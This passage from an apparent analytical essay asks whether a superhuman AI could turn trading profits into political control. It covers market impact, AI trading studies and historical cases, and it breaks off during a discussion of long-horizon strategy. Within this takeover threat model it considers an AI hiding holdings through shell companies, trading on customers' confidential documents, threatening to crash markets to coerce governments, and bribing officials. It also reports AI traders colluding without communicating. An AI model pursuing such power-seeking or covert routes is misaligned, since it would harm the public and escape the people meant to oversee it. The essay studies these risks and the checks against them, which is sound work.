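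An AI would not need direct transfer for everything. So much has been written about finance, diplomacy and military history that a general model already knows a great deal about how people have made fortunes and seized power. But no AI has ever taken over a state, and there is no record of how governments and rival AI systems would respond if one tried. A model would have to work out those rules as it went along, as Astra did in its puzzles, but it would face opponents trying to stop it and could not undo its moves.

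## How much a better trader can earn from markets

Financial markets look like an easier target for an AI than ministries or armies. A trader gets a clear score in dollars, can start with a small account and can do the whole job from a computer. But nobody has an exact simulator of a market to practise on, and other traders change their behaviour when they lose money. A good idea also earns less per dollar as a trader puts more money behind it, a problem chess players don't face.

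### Why prices are hard to beat

A share's price depends on what people expect the company to earn. When a drug company announces that a new medicine works, traders buy its shares until the price reflects the news, and anyone who buys after that gets no bargain. Economists call a market efficient with respect to some piece of information if nobody can earn extra profit by trading on it. In 1970 the economist Eugene Fama distinguished three versions of the claim that markets are efficient. In the weakest, prices reflect all the information contained in past prices. In the next, they reflect all public information, and in the strongest, they reflect private information as well. Few economists believe the strongest version, since company insiders who trade on secrets often make money.

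A trader therefore has to predict better than the market as a whole, which is harder than predicting well. An AI that correctly forecasts that a company's profits will double gains nothing if everyone else already expects it. A trader's earnings depend on their *edge*, which is the price move they correctly expect, on average, beyond what the market price already reflects.

Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz showed in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980) that markets must leave some profit for traders who do research. If prices reflected everything, researchers could not earn back their costs and would stop, and prices would no longer reflect everything. So the market settles where the profit from finding pricing errors roughly covers the cost of the research. Suppose research on a company costs $1 million a year and the errors in its share price are worth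 $5 million a year to whoever finds them. More researchers will join in until each earns only about $1 million. If AI then cuts the cost of research to $100,000, still more will join, and the remaining errors will shrink. Cheap AI that everybody can buy should therefore make markets harder to beat, but an AI that only one trader has could do very well until somebody copies it.

Market data is also poor training material. Capital Gains' *Why It's Hard to Solve the Market* points out that most of a language model's training text was written to communicate, while traders profit by hiding what they are doing. In its example, a clumsy seller's orders would normally push a stock down 1% in a day. One trader learns to recognise such sellers and buys when the stock is down 0.5%. A second trader notices the smaller pattern and buys when it is down 0.45%. An AI later trained on the price records will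 learn that clumsy selling hardly moves the market, because the records don't show how far the price would have fallen without these two traders.

Trading edges tend to survive where they are hard to exploit. In a large study of machine-learning methods for picking stocks, CUHK Business School researchers found that the unusual returns were concentrated in stocks that are difficult to arbitrage, where betting against a wrong price is hard or expensive. The study is older than today's models, but the pattern makes sense because other traders would already have corrected the easy mistakes.

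### What a large order does to the price

Only a limited number of shares are for sale at the current price. A trader who wants more has to pay more, and other traders may notice the buying and raise their prices too. This is market impact, the amount by which a trader's own orders move the price against that trader. *Market Impact in a Latent Order Book* (2018) gives the usual rule for its size, as a fraction of the price:

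impact = *Y* × *σ* × √(*Q* / *V*)

*Q* is the size of the order, *V* is the total amount of the stock traded in a day, *σ* is the stock's daily volatility (roughly the size of its normal daily moves), and *Y* is a constant near 1. If a stock has $1 billion of daily trading and a volatility of 2%, and *Y* is 1, an order for $10 million, or 1% of the day's trading, moves the price by 0.2%, which costs the trader about $20,000. An order four times as large, for $40 million, moves the price by 0.4% and costs about $160,000, or eight times as much.

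The best evidence for the square-root rule comes from Tokyo. Sato and Kanazawa (2024), in *Does the square-root price impact law belong to the strict universal scalings?*, used records of every trading account on the Tokyo Stock Exchange from 2012 to 2019. They estimated the exponent for each of 2,299 sets of stock data and got an average of 0.489, where an exact square root would be 0.5. Their method also gave 0.489 on a simulated market that followed the square root exactly, so the shortfall probably comes from the method. The average *Y* was 0.84. In the United States, Vasaikar (2026), in *Empirical Confirmation of the Square-Root Law of Market Impact*, checked the rule on 178 days of trading in Apple shares and got a *Y* of 0.69, or 0.34 after correcting for a known bias. Vasaikar, an independent researcher working alone, studied only that stock and had to guess which trades belonged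 to the same order.

Buying slowly does not reduce the price impact much. If a trader spreads an order over four days instead of one, total trading is four times as large, which halves √(*Q* / *V*). But prices typically move about twice as far in four days as in one, so *σ* doubles and the impact stays the same. In real markets, the way a trader splits up an order makes some difference, and *Market Impact in a Latent Order Book* describes the rule as a good first approximation.

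### The best size for an order

Call the edge *α*. A trader who buys *Q* dollars' worth of a stock expects to gain *αQ* and pays the impact on the whole order, so the profit is

*αQ* − *Yσ* × *Q*^(3/2) / *V*^(1/2)

Small orders waste the edge and very large ones cost more than they gain. The best size is where buying one more dollar's worth adds as much cost as gain. Setting the derivative to zero gives *α* = (3/2) × *Yσ*√(*Q* / *V*), and solving for *Q* gives

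*Q*\* = *V* × (2*α* / 3*Yσ*)²

At this size the impact uses up exactly two-thirds of the edge. The trader keeps the other third, so the profit is *αQ*\*/3. For the stock with $1 billion of daily trading, the results are:

| Edge | Best order | Share of the day's trading | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | $6.9 million | 0.7% | $5,800 |
| 0.5% | $28 million | 2.8% | $46,000 |
| 1% | $111 million | 11% | $370,000 |
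| 2% | $444 million | 44% | $3 million |
| 3% | $1 billion | 100% | $10 million |

Profit grows with the cube of a trader's edge, so doubling the edge multiplies profit by eight. A modest improvement in forecasting could therefore be worth a great deal to a superhuman trader.

The last two rows should not be taken literally, though. *Co-impact* (2018) found that the square-root rule holds reasonably well for orders between about 0.1% and 10% of a day's trading. If the trader never goes above 10%, the largest order here is $100 million, at a cost of 0.63%. At that size, an edge of 2% earns $1.4 million and an edge of 4% earns $3.4 million. Once the trader reaches the limit, doubling the edge only makes the profit two to three times as large.

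The formula understates profit by applying the final price to every share, although the first shares are cheaper, and overstates it by leaving out the cost of selling later. The value of *Y* matters more than these simplifications. The best orders and profits are proportional to 1/*Y*², so they are all four times as large if *Y* is 0.5 instead of 1.

### Near-perfect foresight

An AI that knew every morning how much each American stock would rise or fall that day could earn about $240 billion a year if it paid for price impact only when opening its positions. This estimate assumes that investors trade $1 trillion of US shares a day, a round number roughly in line with recent years, and that the typical stock has a daily volatility of 2%, which means it moves about 1.6% on an average day. If the AI traded 10% of the volume in every stock, it would pay 0.63% in impact and keep about 0.97% of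 $100 billion, or nearly $1 billion a day. If it paid the same impact again to close its positions, the annual total would drop to roughly $84 billion.

Either figure would make the AI's owner by far the most successful trader in history. But the $240 billion assumes almost perfect knowledge of the future, and the US federal government spends that much in less than two weeks.

Nobody has tested the rule at anything near this scale. The studies measured orders in one stock at a time, placed by traders who were usually only slightly better informed than everyone else. If an AI took the profitable side of a tenth of all trading every day, other traders would almost certainly notice their losses. Some would stop trading, which would shrink *V*, and others would try to detect and copy the AI's orders. The AI's actual profit would probably be well below the formula's estimate, at least after the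 first few months.

Foresight over longer periods would be worth more. Suppose the AI knows that our example stock will double within a year, and it buys 10% of the volume on each of 250 trading days. It ends up with $25 billion of shares, and the rule gives an impact of 10%. Even after paying to sell, it would make more than $15 billion on one company. So daily volume limits profits from small, short-lived mispricings much more than profits from important information that takes a year to come out. But markets offer far fewer chances to practise one-year forecasts, and a buyer of that much of a large company must normally disclose its stake long before it finishes buying.

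### The Medallion fund

The closest real case to a superhuman trader is Medallion, a fund run by Renaissance Technologies, which hires scientists to find small statistical patterns in prices and trades on them automatically. Gregory Zuckerman's *The Man Who Solved the Market* (2019) reports that Medallion returned an average of about 66% a year before fees between 1988 and 2018, and made more than $100 billion in trading profits. The fund made its money from a very large number of slightly favourable bets, and one of its executives reportedly said that about 50.75% of its trades were successful.

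A fund that started with $20 million and grew by 66% a year for 30 years would end up with about $80 trillion. Medallion never came close to that, because it stopped reinvesting most of its profits. Renaissance closed the fund to new outside investors in 1993, later bought out the remaining ones, and for years has kept it at around $10 billion by paying out the gains to its employees and owners. It probably limited the fund's size because larger orders would have eliminated its trading advantage. Renaissance's funds for outside investors are much bigger and trade more slowly, and their returns have been ordinary by comparison. One of them lost about a fifth of its value in 2020, while Medallion reportedly gained 76%.

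Medallion's 66% return on $10 billion is $6.6 billion a year. The formula gives a similar figure, about $5.8 billion, for a trader with a 0.5% edge every trading day in 500 stocks like the one in the table. The match is partly luck, since Medallion holds many other assets and uses borrowed money, but it suggests that the formula is not wildly wrong. If the cube rule held, a new system with twice Medallion's edge in the same markets would make around $50 billion a year. Over a decade that would be an enormous fortune, but far too little to buy the whole economy.

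### An AI that sees only prices

These calculations assume the AI has an edge. *The Limits of AI Trading* (Dou, Goldstein and colleagues, 2026) examines where that edge would come from and who would lose to it. Its results, presented in July 2026, are theorems about a simplified market.

People in this market trade a single asset over and over. Its true value, *v*, changes at random each round. Each human trader gets a private signal, which is the true value plus some error. The AI traders get no signals. They see only the price, *p*, and learn by trial and error which rule for responding to it makes the most money. A trader who buys *x* units earns

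(*v* − *p*)*x* − (*γ*/2)*x*²

where the second term is a trading cost that rises with the size of the order. There are also noise traders, who buy and sell for reasons that have nothing to do with value, such as needing cash. The price ends up as a blurred mixture of what the humans know and what the noise traders happen to do.

The human traders differ in sophistication. The least sophisticated, whom economists call "cursed", use their own signals correctly but don't use the price to learn about other people's. More sophisticated traders also learn from the price and anticipate how the others, including the AI traders, will react to it, and the most sophisticated do this perfectly.

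The first theorem, on herding, is that under certain conditions the AI traders all end up with the same strategy, even though they start with different rules and settings. A perfectly rational person with no private information would use that strategy too. The main condition is that the traders' own behaviour affects prices only weakly while they learn.

As more AI traders crowd into the same strategy, their orders move the price against all of them, and each trader's profit falls towards zero.

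The third main result is that the most sophisticated humans always earn more than the AI traders. They can learn everything the AI can from the price, and they also have their own signals. They trade less aggressively than they otherwise would, which leaves the AI less to exploit.

Even cursed traders sometimes beat the AI. In one worked example, 30% of the traders are cursed, 30% are fully sophisticated and 40% are AI. If the standard deviation of noise trading is above 0.3 on the model's scale, the cursed traders always beat the AI, because prices are too noisy for it to learn enough from them. If it is below 0.15, the AI beats the cursed traders only when their private signals are neither very good nor very bad. Very good signals are worth more than anything the AI can learn from the price, and very bad signals add too little information to the price for the AI to learn from it.

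These results depend mostly on the assumption that the AI sees only prices. A trader who also has other useful information would be expected to do better. Dou and colleagues chose the assumption to separate the value of learning from the value of information, and their theorems show that clever learning can't make up for missing information. But the theorems don't apply to a general model that reads company accounts, court filings and news in every language.

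### An AI with private information

If an AI had the same private signals as the best humans and reasoned as well as they do, there would be no reason for it to earn less. If its signals were better, then by the theorem's logic the AI would have the advantage, and the humans would have to use the price to guess what it knew.

An AI could profit from public information. For example, a small supplier in Vietnam might mention in a local filing that it has lost its main customer. The first trader to work out which American company is in trouble has an advantage until others work it out too. General models should be good at this kind of work. An AI company whose models handled confidential documents for thousands of businesses might have even more valuable information. Trading on those documents would generally be illegal, and customers would leave once they found out, but an AI acting for itself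 might not care about either.

The crowding theorem would still be a problem in the common case where many traders rent the same model and give it the same documents. They would tend to reach the same conclusions at the same time, and their orders would quickly remove the profit.

Predicting the future more accurately than other investors might not be enough to beat the market. Song and Jain (2022), in *Can artificial intelligence beat the stock market?*, built a theoretical market in which AI investors have this advantage. They found that the AI investors do not always beat the market in the long run and can even die out, depending on how the market works.

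### Algorithms that collude

The AI traders considered so far compete with each other, but they might earn more by cooperating, possibly without agreeing to do so. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) simulates a market in which two AI traders both know what an asset is worth. If both trade heavily on that knowledge, the price quickly moves to the true value and neither makes much. They both make more if they both hold back, but each then has an incentive to trade a little harder than the other.

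The traders were simple reinforcement-learning programs that could not communicate. Each kept a table of the expected profit from each possible order and updated it after every round. Dou, Goldstein and Ji ran each experiment 1,000 times and scored the profits on a scale where 0 is ordinary competition and 1 is a perfect cartel. The average score was above 0 at every level of noise trading they tried.

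The programs learned to collude in two ways. The first, which Dou, Goldstein and Ji call "artificial intelligence", occurred when there was little noise and many investors ignored new information. The programs learned to treat an unusual price as a sign that one of them had traded too aggressively. Both then traded aggressively for a while, which hurt them both, and the threat of this deterred cheating. The second, which they call "artificial stupidity", occurred when there was a lot of noise. Large orders sometimes lost a lot of money through bad luck. A program that had such a loss gave large orders a low score and stopped trying them, so it never learned that they were usually profitable. A lucky gain had no such lasting effect, because the program kept repeating the order until its score came back down. Over time both programs became too cautious, which happened to benefit them both.

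This is a proof of concept rather than a forecast. The two programs were identical, and their strategies took between about 20 million and 50 billion rounds to stabilize, in a market whose rules never changed. The result also fits poorly with the idea of one AI taking over the market, because the extra profit depends on every trader holding back. Dou, Goldstein and Ji think traders would avoid using a better algorithm, because rivals would respond with better ones of their own until almost nobody made a profit. That seems right if the rivals can catch up, but a trader confident of staying ahead would have no reason to avoid using a better algorithm.

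Other simulations suggest that AI traders can also hinder each other. *(Deep) Learning to Trade* (Gufler, Sangiorgi and Tarantino, 2025) modelled ten large American stocks using real data and let one, two or five AI traders learn to trade each stock. The traders used neural networks, saw only public information and could not collude. The study compared them with an ideal trader who understood exactly how the market worked.

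A single AI trader with wealth equal to 1% of the company's market value earned about 3.7% per period, compared with 4.6% for the ideal trader. With wealth equal to 10%, the ideal trader's return fell to 2.2% because its own orders moved the price so much, and the AI trader earned roughly nothing. Five AI traders who together held that much wealth lost nearly 2%, whereas ideal traders in their position would have earned 1.2%.

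Part of the problem was that all five were experimenting at once. Each one's trial orders moved the price at random, and the others couldn't separate these moves from the effects of their own trades. An AI trader that learned alongside ideal traders instead did up to 2.8% better. The programs are much simpler than a modern general model, which could at least read about market impact before it started trading. But the fall in the ideal trader's returns is not caused by poor learning, and any large AI fund would face the same limit.

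### Language models with real money

Since late 2025, people have been giving language models money to trade. In the first season of the best-known contest, Nof1's Alpha Arena, six models received $10,000 each and traded cryptocurrencies for just over two weeks, all with the same prompts, according to Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto*. When the season ended on 3 November 2025, Alibaba's Qwen3 Max had $12,231 and DeepSeek had $10,489. The other four had lost between 42% and 59% of their money, according to the final balances in ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament*. The six models' combined balance fell from $60,000 to about $42,300.

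A follow-up season ended a month later. ForkLog's *AI Model Grok 4.2 Triumphs in Trading Tournament* reports that an unreleased version of xAI's Grok won, making money in all four two-week competitions and gaining 12% on average. An earlier Grok had come fifth out of six in the first season. The new version may have been better, but with so few accounts and such short contests, luck could easily explain both results.

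A much larger record comes from DXRG, a company that runs trading agents for its users. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) describes 3,505 accounts that traded real cryptocurrency for 21 days in February and March 2026. All used the same Qwen model, with settings and instructions from their owners. The median account ended with 49% of its money, and only 16% made a profit. However, the conditions were harsh. The agents could trade only 12 joke currencies and paid a 2.3% fee on every trade, and the rules regularly eliminated the weakest currency.

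DXRG's second group of agents is a fairer test, though most of these accounts used pretend money at real prices. Over four days in August, the agents made money on 41% of their completed trades, compared with 50% for a matched group of ordinary human traders. Over a week, 15% of the agents were ahead, compared with 53% of the humans. The agents borrowed just as heavily in volatile markets as in calm ones. Of their positions, 43% were at least 3% ahead at some point in the first day, but about half of those ended in a loss. When Barton and colleagues replayed 416 real situations with several leading models, they found no significant difference between the models in the quality of their decisions. This suggests that a stronger general model would not necessarily have traded better, at least over a few hours.

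An owner would want more from a trading agent than profit. *AStockArena* (Liu, Lai and colleagues, 2026) had 13 models trade Chinese shares in real time and checked whether each trade matched the evidence the model had and the state of its account. At least one discrepancy appeared in 73% of the cases where a model traded, most commonly a lack of supporting evidence.

### Why backtests mislead

Live contests are slow, so most researchers use backtests, in which a trading system makes decisions on old data without being given what came next. This often fails with language models, because their training data may include accounts of the months they are supposed to predict. *Look-Ahead-Bench* (2026) cites work in which GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, recalled closing levels of the S&P 500 share index to within 1% for dates covered by its training data, but made enormous errors for later dates. Sury's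 *Keeping Humans in the Loop* describes a study, *Profit Mirage*, in which trading agents sometimes earned returns of thousands of percent in backtests. On data from after the models' training period, the best agents lost at least half of their performance, and many had no measurable advantage.

The most careful test so far is *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Wang, November 2026), which ran six models 91 times through three periods of the US stock market: the crash and recovery of 2020, the falling market of 2022, and January to November 2026. Once a week, each model received prices and headlines for 56 large companies and could hold stock in up to ten of them. The software replayed the recorded decisions with fake data for later dates to check that no real data from those dates had leaked into the models' inputs.

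The "beta" in the title is the return from exposure to the market as a whole, and people often extend the term to cover exposure to broad groups of shares, such as fast-growing companies. "Alpha" is the rest of the return, which would include any gain from skill at picking stocks. None of the 91 runs had a statistically significant alpha. In the median run, exposure to the market and to such groups accounted for 78% of the return. Wang also compared each decision with the same decision applied to a random stock from the same industry on the same day. The models' decisions ranked at the 54th percentile on average, while chance would give the 50th. A simple rule of buying stocks that had been rising made more money than any of the models.

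Wang also measured how easily a backtest can go wrong. One simple rule buys a stock for a day after good earnings news and bets against it after bad news. If the test matches headlines to prices by date alone, the rule appears to earn 0.32% per trade. But many companies publish their results after the market closes, so the test lets the rule trade before the news is out. With the correct times, the rule loses 0.07% per trade. A model can also do well in a backtest by remembering what happened. GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller OpenAI model, was right 75% of the time when it guessed the direction of individual stocks' moves in 2022 without being given any data. Chance also matters more than most rankings show. Two runs of the same model that differed only in their random starting point ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average, while the gap between the best and worst models in 2026 was only 8.7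 points.

These results are strong evidence that an ordinary language model with public news and prices has little or no edge in large American stocks, roughly as one would expect in an efficient market. They are weaker evidence about the best AI traders. Wang tested small and mid-sized models, not the strongest ones available in November 2026. The models saw at most three headlines per stock and could not do their own research. A firm whose AI beat the market would also have good reason to keep it secret, as Renaissance did for decades, so a large edge is unlikely to appear in public contests and benchmarks.

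## Whether wealth can be turned into control

If an AI or its controller got past the limits on trading profits and made a fortune much larger than Medallion's, it could buy assets, labour and shares, which carry votes on who runs a company. It could pay for election campaigns, lobbyists and newspapers. It could also hurt people financially, for instance by hoarding something they need or betting against a currency their government is defending.

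Wealth depends on other people's cooperation. A bank balance is a debt the bank owes its customer, and a share is an entry in a register. A futures contract, an agreement to buy or sell something later at a price set now, has value only if somebody makes the losing side pay. Courts, exchanges, banks and governments usually honour such claims, but they can refuse. Gold in a private vault needs less cooperation, and so does cryptocurrency if only the owner has the password. The owner must still find somebody willing to exchange computers, land or labour for it.

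### The Hunts' silver

In the summer of 1979 the Hunts, a Texas oil family, began adding to their already large holdings of silver. By the end of the year they and related companies had more than 195 million ounces, worth about $6.6 billion at market prices, according to *The Silver Crisis of 1980* (1982), a staff report by the US Securities and Exchange Commission. That was about 15% of estimated world stocks. The price rose from under $10 an ounce before August to more than $50 on 17 January 1980. About half the position was in futures, where a $30,000 deposit controlled more than $170,000 worth of silver.

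The Hunts and one other group of traders owned over half the silver available for delivery on COMEX, the New York metals exchange. They also held March futures for 122% of that silver, according to Berkovitz's statement at a hearing of the US futures regulator (*Speculative Position Limits and Metals*, 2010). If they had insisted on delivery, the sellers of those futures might have had to buy silver from the Hunts at whatever price the Hunts asked.

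COMEX had no limit on how much silver one trader could control until 7 January, when it capped each trader at 2,000 contracts, or 10 million ounces. The Los Angeles Times' *Hunt Brothers Accused of Manipulating Silver Futures in '79 and '80* reports that the regulator had pressed for limits. Later that month the exchange accepted only orders that closed existing positions. A trader quoted in Financial Advisor's *Hunt's Death Revives Memory of Billions Lost on Silver Wager* described this as "basically outlawing the buying of silver". By 27 March the price was $10.80 an ounce. The Hunts could not meet their brokers' demands for cash and defaulted, with silver debts of about $1.75 billion. They eventually repaid their brokers with the help of a $1.1 billion loan.

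The new rules were probably not the only cause of the fall, since the high price had also led people to sell old coins and family heirlooms. The Hunts and others complained that some of the exchange's governors, or their employers, had bet on silver falling. The futures regulator reviewed the matter and found no proof of a conflict of interest. But COMEX changed its rules again on 26 March, this time to help the Hunts' brokers, by cutting the required deposits by a third. Unlike a chess program, the Hunts faced opponents who could change the rules during the game.

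### Soros and the pound

In 1992 Britain belonged to the European Exchange Rate Mechanism, which required the Bank of England to keep the pound above a fixed floor against the German mark. The investor George Soros thought the floor was too high. His fund borrowed pounds and sold them, expecting to buy them back for less. A former colleague recalls in INET's *Economic Questions* that the fund's position was about $15 billion, while Britain had only around $22 billion in reserves. On 16 September the government raised interest rates from 10% to 12%, announced a further rise to 15%, and left the mechanism that evening.

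The Bank of England sold almost $40 billion of foreign currency in August and September 1992, according to The Herald's *John Major's government hid cost of Black Wednesday*, and its reserves fell from $18 billion to minus $16 billion. HM Treasury's *The cost of Black Wednesday reconsidered* (2005) puts the loss at £3.3 billion. Soros reportedly made £1 billion.

Market impact was much less of a problem than usual, because the Bank had promised to buy every pound offered at the floor. An AI could look for similar promises elsewhere, though governments can withdraw them, as Britain did.

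Soros defeated the Bank of England but gained no authority over it. Ministers still decided policy, and in October 1992 they gave the Bank responsibility for an inflation target. The Bank became independent in 1997, according to the University of Portsmouth's *Why Black Wednesday still matters*. The governing party's support fell from 43% to 29% in one monthly poll, but voters decided who would replace it.

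Soros may not have caused the exit. Robert Johnson, who worked on the trade, says in Proto Thema's *Robert Johnson* (2017) that the fund acted "smarter and faster than other people", but that the exit would have happened within two months anyway. He has some reason to play down the fund's role. But if he is right, Soros made his money by predicting the government's defeat and had much less power over events than the legend suggests.

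### Borrowed money and frozen money

Long-Term Capital Management was a hedge fund, a lightly regulated fund for wealthy investors, and its partners included two Nobel laureates in economics. It began 1998 with $4.8 billion in capital and held more than $125 billion in assets at the end of August. The President's Working Group on Financial Markets' *Hedge Funds, Leverage, and the Lessons of Long-Term Capital Management* (1999) puts the ratio of those assets to that starting capital at more than 25 to 1. At that ratio, a 4% fall in the value of the assets wipes out the owners' money.

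After Russia defaulted on some of its debt that August, the fund lost $1.8 billion in a month. Its remaining $2.3 billion of capital supported assets about 54 times as large, so a further fall of less than 2% in their value would have wiped out that capital. The fund could not sell quickly without increasing its losses. In September, fourteen of the firms it dealt with put in about $3.6 billion in exchange for 90% of the fund and control of its operations.

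The fund could borrow so much partly because its partners' reputation and record discouraged lenders from asking questions. Lenders might be just as reluctant to question an AI with a brilliant trading record. But borrowing gives lenders a way to take over if the trader makes a bad mistake, or if prices move the wrong way for long enough.

A trader that never borrows can still lose access to its money. Within days of Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the United States, the European Union and their allies froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves, nearly half the total. Russia's nuclear weapons did not prevent the freeze. Much of the frozen money was in securities at Euroclear, a Belgian company that holds them for banks and governments.

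The freeze did not stop the war either. Russia still had its army, oil revenue and the gold in its own vaults. An AI-run fund whose wealth was in shares and bonds would have no such resources to fall back on after a freeze. An AI that had already acquired factories and armed supporters in a friendly country would be harder to stop.

### Disrupting markets

Causing a financial crisis takes much less skill than controlling what happens afterwards. On 6 May 2010, an investment company's program began selling about $4.1 billion of futures on the S&P 500 share index, regardless of price. Other automated traders reacted, and the Dow Jones index of large American companies fell to about 9% below the previous day's close before recovering most of the loss within minutes. An automatic five-second pause in futures trading helped end this "flash crash", and exchanges later cancelled the trades made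 at the most extreme prices.

On 1 August 2012, faulty software at Knight Capital, a large American trading firm, sent millions of unintended orders in about 45 minutes. Knight itself suffered most of the damage, losing more than $460 million. Exchanges cancelled only a few of the trades. Knight needed emergency investment to survive and merged with a competitor the following year.

Large traders can do more lasting harm, especially to small countries. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates regulators internationally, reported that after the crises of 1997 and 1998, officials in some small and medium-sized economies worried that heavily indebted funds had destabilised their markets. The President's Working Group on Financial Markets thought that such funds could affect markets "in some circumstances and for limited periods", but that they had not played a significant role in starting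 those crises.

An AI might threaten to crash a market unless a government met its demands. The threat would be more credible if the AI could attack several markets at once and had little of its own money at risk. But governments can suspend trading, and carrying out the threat would give them a strong reason to find the AI and close its accounts.

In April 2025, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that trading models might learn that market stress is profitable and act to make it more likely, even if nobody had intended this. It also worried that many firms using similar models might sell at the same time. In October 2025, the Financial Stability Board concentrated on financial firms' dependence on a few AI suppliers and on gaps in the data that regulators need to monitor this dependence. These are serious risks of instability, but the ability to cause a crash would not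 by itself give an AI the power to govern.

### Legal limits and ways around them

Banks and brokers must check who their customers are and, if the customer is a company, who owns it. These checks mainly hinder an AI acting for itself, which would need a person to open an account for it.

An AI system could use shell companies to hide the size of its holdings. The Hunt family bought silver through around 20 brokers and a Bermuda company half-controlled by two Saudi investors. This hid the family's position from lenders better than from the exchange, COMEX. The brokers never learned how much silver the family held elsewhere, and the public heard nothing until the day the price hit bottom. But COMEX could see that a few traders held very large positions, and it acted more than two months before the default.

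*Long-Term Capital Management* (1999), a report by the US Congress's audit office, GAO, found that regulators had limited ability to identify the kind of risk the fund posed. A superhuman AI could presumably hide its activities better than the Hunts did, but each company or human assistant it used would be another possible source of a leak.

Other rules apply as holdings grow. In the United States, an investor who acquires more than 5% of a listed company's voting shares must generally disclose it within days. Competition authorities can block mergers, and many governments can stop foreigners from buying sensitive businesses. Berkovitz describes a rule that, close to delivery, limited a trader's position in a metals contract to a quarter of the estimated deliverable supply. Metals had no such limits until the Hunt crisis, and a few years before it a government advisory committee had dismissed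 them as of little use. An AI could exploit other gaps in the rules, but authorities can close a gap quickly once they see a danger.

A patient buyer might never cause alarm. BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, three American investment managers, together hold about a fifth of the shares in a typical large American company, and they built up these holdings legally over decades. An AI-run fund could do something similar. But the three managers mostly invest their clients' money, which the clients can withdraw. The fund would also need decades, during which other people's AI would improve.

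The AI could instead spend its money before anyone froze it. Data centres full of computer chips would be useful whatever happened to its bank accounts, although they are large, need a lot of electricity and stand on some government's territory. Political influence is harder to confiscate but unreliable, because no enforceable contract stops a politician from accepting a donation and then voting the other way. Michael Bloomberg spent about $1 billion of his own money on the 2020 Democratic presidential primaries and won only American Samoa.

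Governments might also come to depend on the AI's owner. In June 2025 President Trump threatened to cancel government contracts with Elon Musk's companies. Musk replied that SpaceX would retire the spacecraft NASA relied on to carry astronauts to the space station, then withdrew the threat within hours. The government and Musk's companies depended on each other, but a government could in principle seize a rocket company and keep its engineers at work. It would be in a much worse position if an AI that obeyed only its owner ran the power grid or the army's logistics and no human staff could take over.

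The best historical example of wealth becoming political control is probably the East India Company. In 1757 it won the Battle of Plassey after secretly promising a general on the other side that he could rule Bengal. It went on to govern much of India with its own army. But central authority there was already collapsing, and the company had a British charter and British military support. Parliament took over its territories in 1858. An AI with enough money might gain control of a similarly weak state today, though controlling a major power would be harder.

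### How much money would be enough

An AI that could predict daily moves in American shares almost perfectly might make about $240 billion a year, on the more generous of the earlier estimates. That is more than the annual output of most countries. The table compares it with a few things that someone seeking control might want. The figure for shares assumes the world's listed companies are worth $140 trillion and ignores the higher prices a buyer would have to pay.

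| What the money would pay for | Approximate cost | Compared with $240 billion a year |
|---|---|---|
| As much as all sides spent on the 2024 US federal elections | $16 billion | Less than a month's profit |
| Armed forces with the US military's 2024 budget | $1 trillion a year | Four times the annual profit |
| Armed forces with the whole world's 2024 military budget | $2.7 trillion a year | Eleven times the annual profit |
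| Half the world's listed shares | $70 trillion | Nearly 300 years' profit |

Reinvesting the profits might not shorten the 300 years much, because the value of the remaining shares would probably grow at a similar rate. Better long-term forecasts or a large business outside trading could shorten that time considerably. But an owner of half the world's shares would still depend on courts to enforce its votes, and governments could change company law or take the shares away.

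No sum of money therefore meets Bostrom's definition by itself. The owner would have to turn it into something that still worked after every bank and government refused to cooperate. One option is armed forces, or machines that do the same job, strong enough to defeat any coalition of the remaining states. That would probably take trillions of dollars a year for many years and a defence against nuclear weapons, and the major powers would have to allow it. The other option is control of the leading states' existing forces. This could cost far less, perhaps only a few billion dollars in bribes and campaign spending, but nobody sells such control at a known price, so political skill would matter more than the size of the fortune.

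## Whether better reasoning pays over long horizons

An AI that could not buy control of a major state would have to get it by planning better than everyone else, probably over several years. Chess programs beat people partly by looking further ahead, and a superhuman AI could conceivably do the same with elections, companies and armies. In their 2022 essay *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argue that this is unlikely to work. They expected AI to overtake people at software engineering, hacking and parts of science within a few decades, but doubted that it would have much advantage in long-term strategy.

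### The case against a master strategist

The essay divides work by how soon someone can judge the result. Engineers can test a bridge design before anyone drives across it, so designing a bridge counts as a short-term goal even if it takes a year. Choosing a company's strategy for the next decade is a long-term goal because nobody can assess the strategy with confidence until the company has tried it. Long-term goals have long planning horizons, which means that decisions must account for consequences far in the future.

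Barak and Edelman think that an AI trying to take over would face people equipped with powerful AI of their own, not the humans of today, as is often imagined. They expect that by the time somebody builds a powerful AI with long-term goals, people will have powerful short-term systems that write code, find security holes and simulate the effects of decisions. The long-term AI could beat people who use these systems only if long-term AI were far more useful than short-term AI in several important fields, so that any country or company without it fell behind. Barak and Edelman accept that powerful long-term AI may exist one day, but they doubt that it would be so much more useful.

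Barak and Edelman doubt that better reasoning helps much over long horizons, mainly because the future gets harder to predict the further away it is. A large weather model easily beats a simple rule for tomorrow's weather, but it barely beats the seasonal average for a particular day three months from now. They expect economies and politics to behave similarly, since both involve huge numbers of people reacting to one another. On this view, extra intelligence adds almost nothing to predictions beyond a certain distance into the future. A superhuman strategist would then have its largest advantage in decisions with near-term results, and people would have AI help with those too.

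Training is another obstacle, because reinforcement learning needs a score and a long plan may produce one only at the end. If every step carries a 1% chance of a fatal mistake, 37% of attempts get through 100 steps, but only about one in 23,000 gets through 1,000, which leaves almost no successes to learn from. AlphaZero avoided this problem because chess, unlike a merger or a war, has few legal moves and can be restarted any number of times.

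Barak and Edelman therefore expect developers to train AI mainly on short tasks, and they doubt that this training would produce long-term goals by accident. They imagine a program that writes software and the tests for its own future work. It could write a faulty test, accepting a low score now in return for high scores on later tasks. But its training rewarded each task separately, so they see no reason for it to accept the low score.

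### The chief executive and the adviser

In the essay's central thought experiment, one firm has a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers, and a competing firm consists entirely of AI. An AI adviser might suggest selling a product at a loss to gain market share. The human chief executive can understand the reason, make the decision and see whether market share rises.

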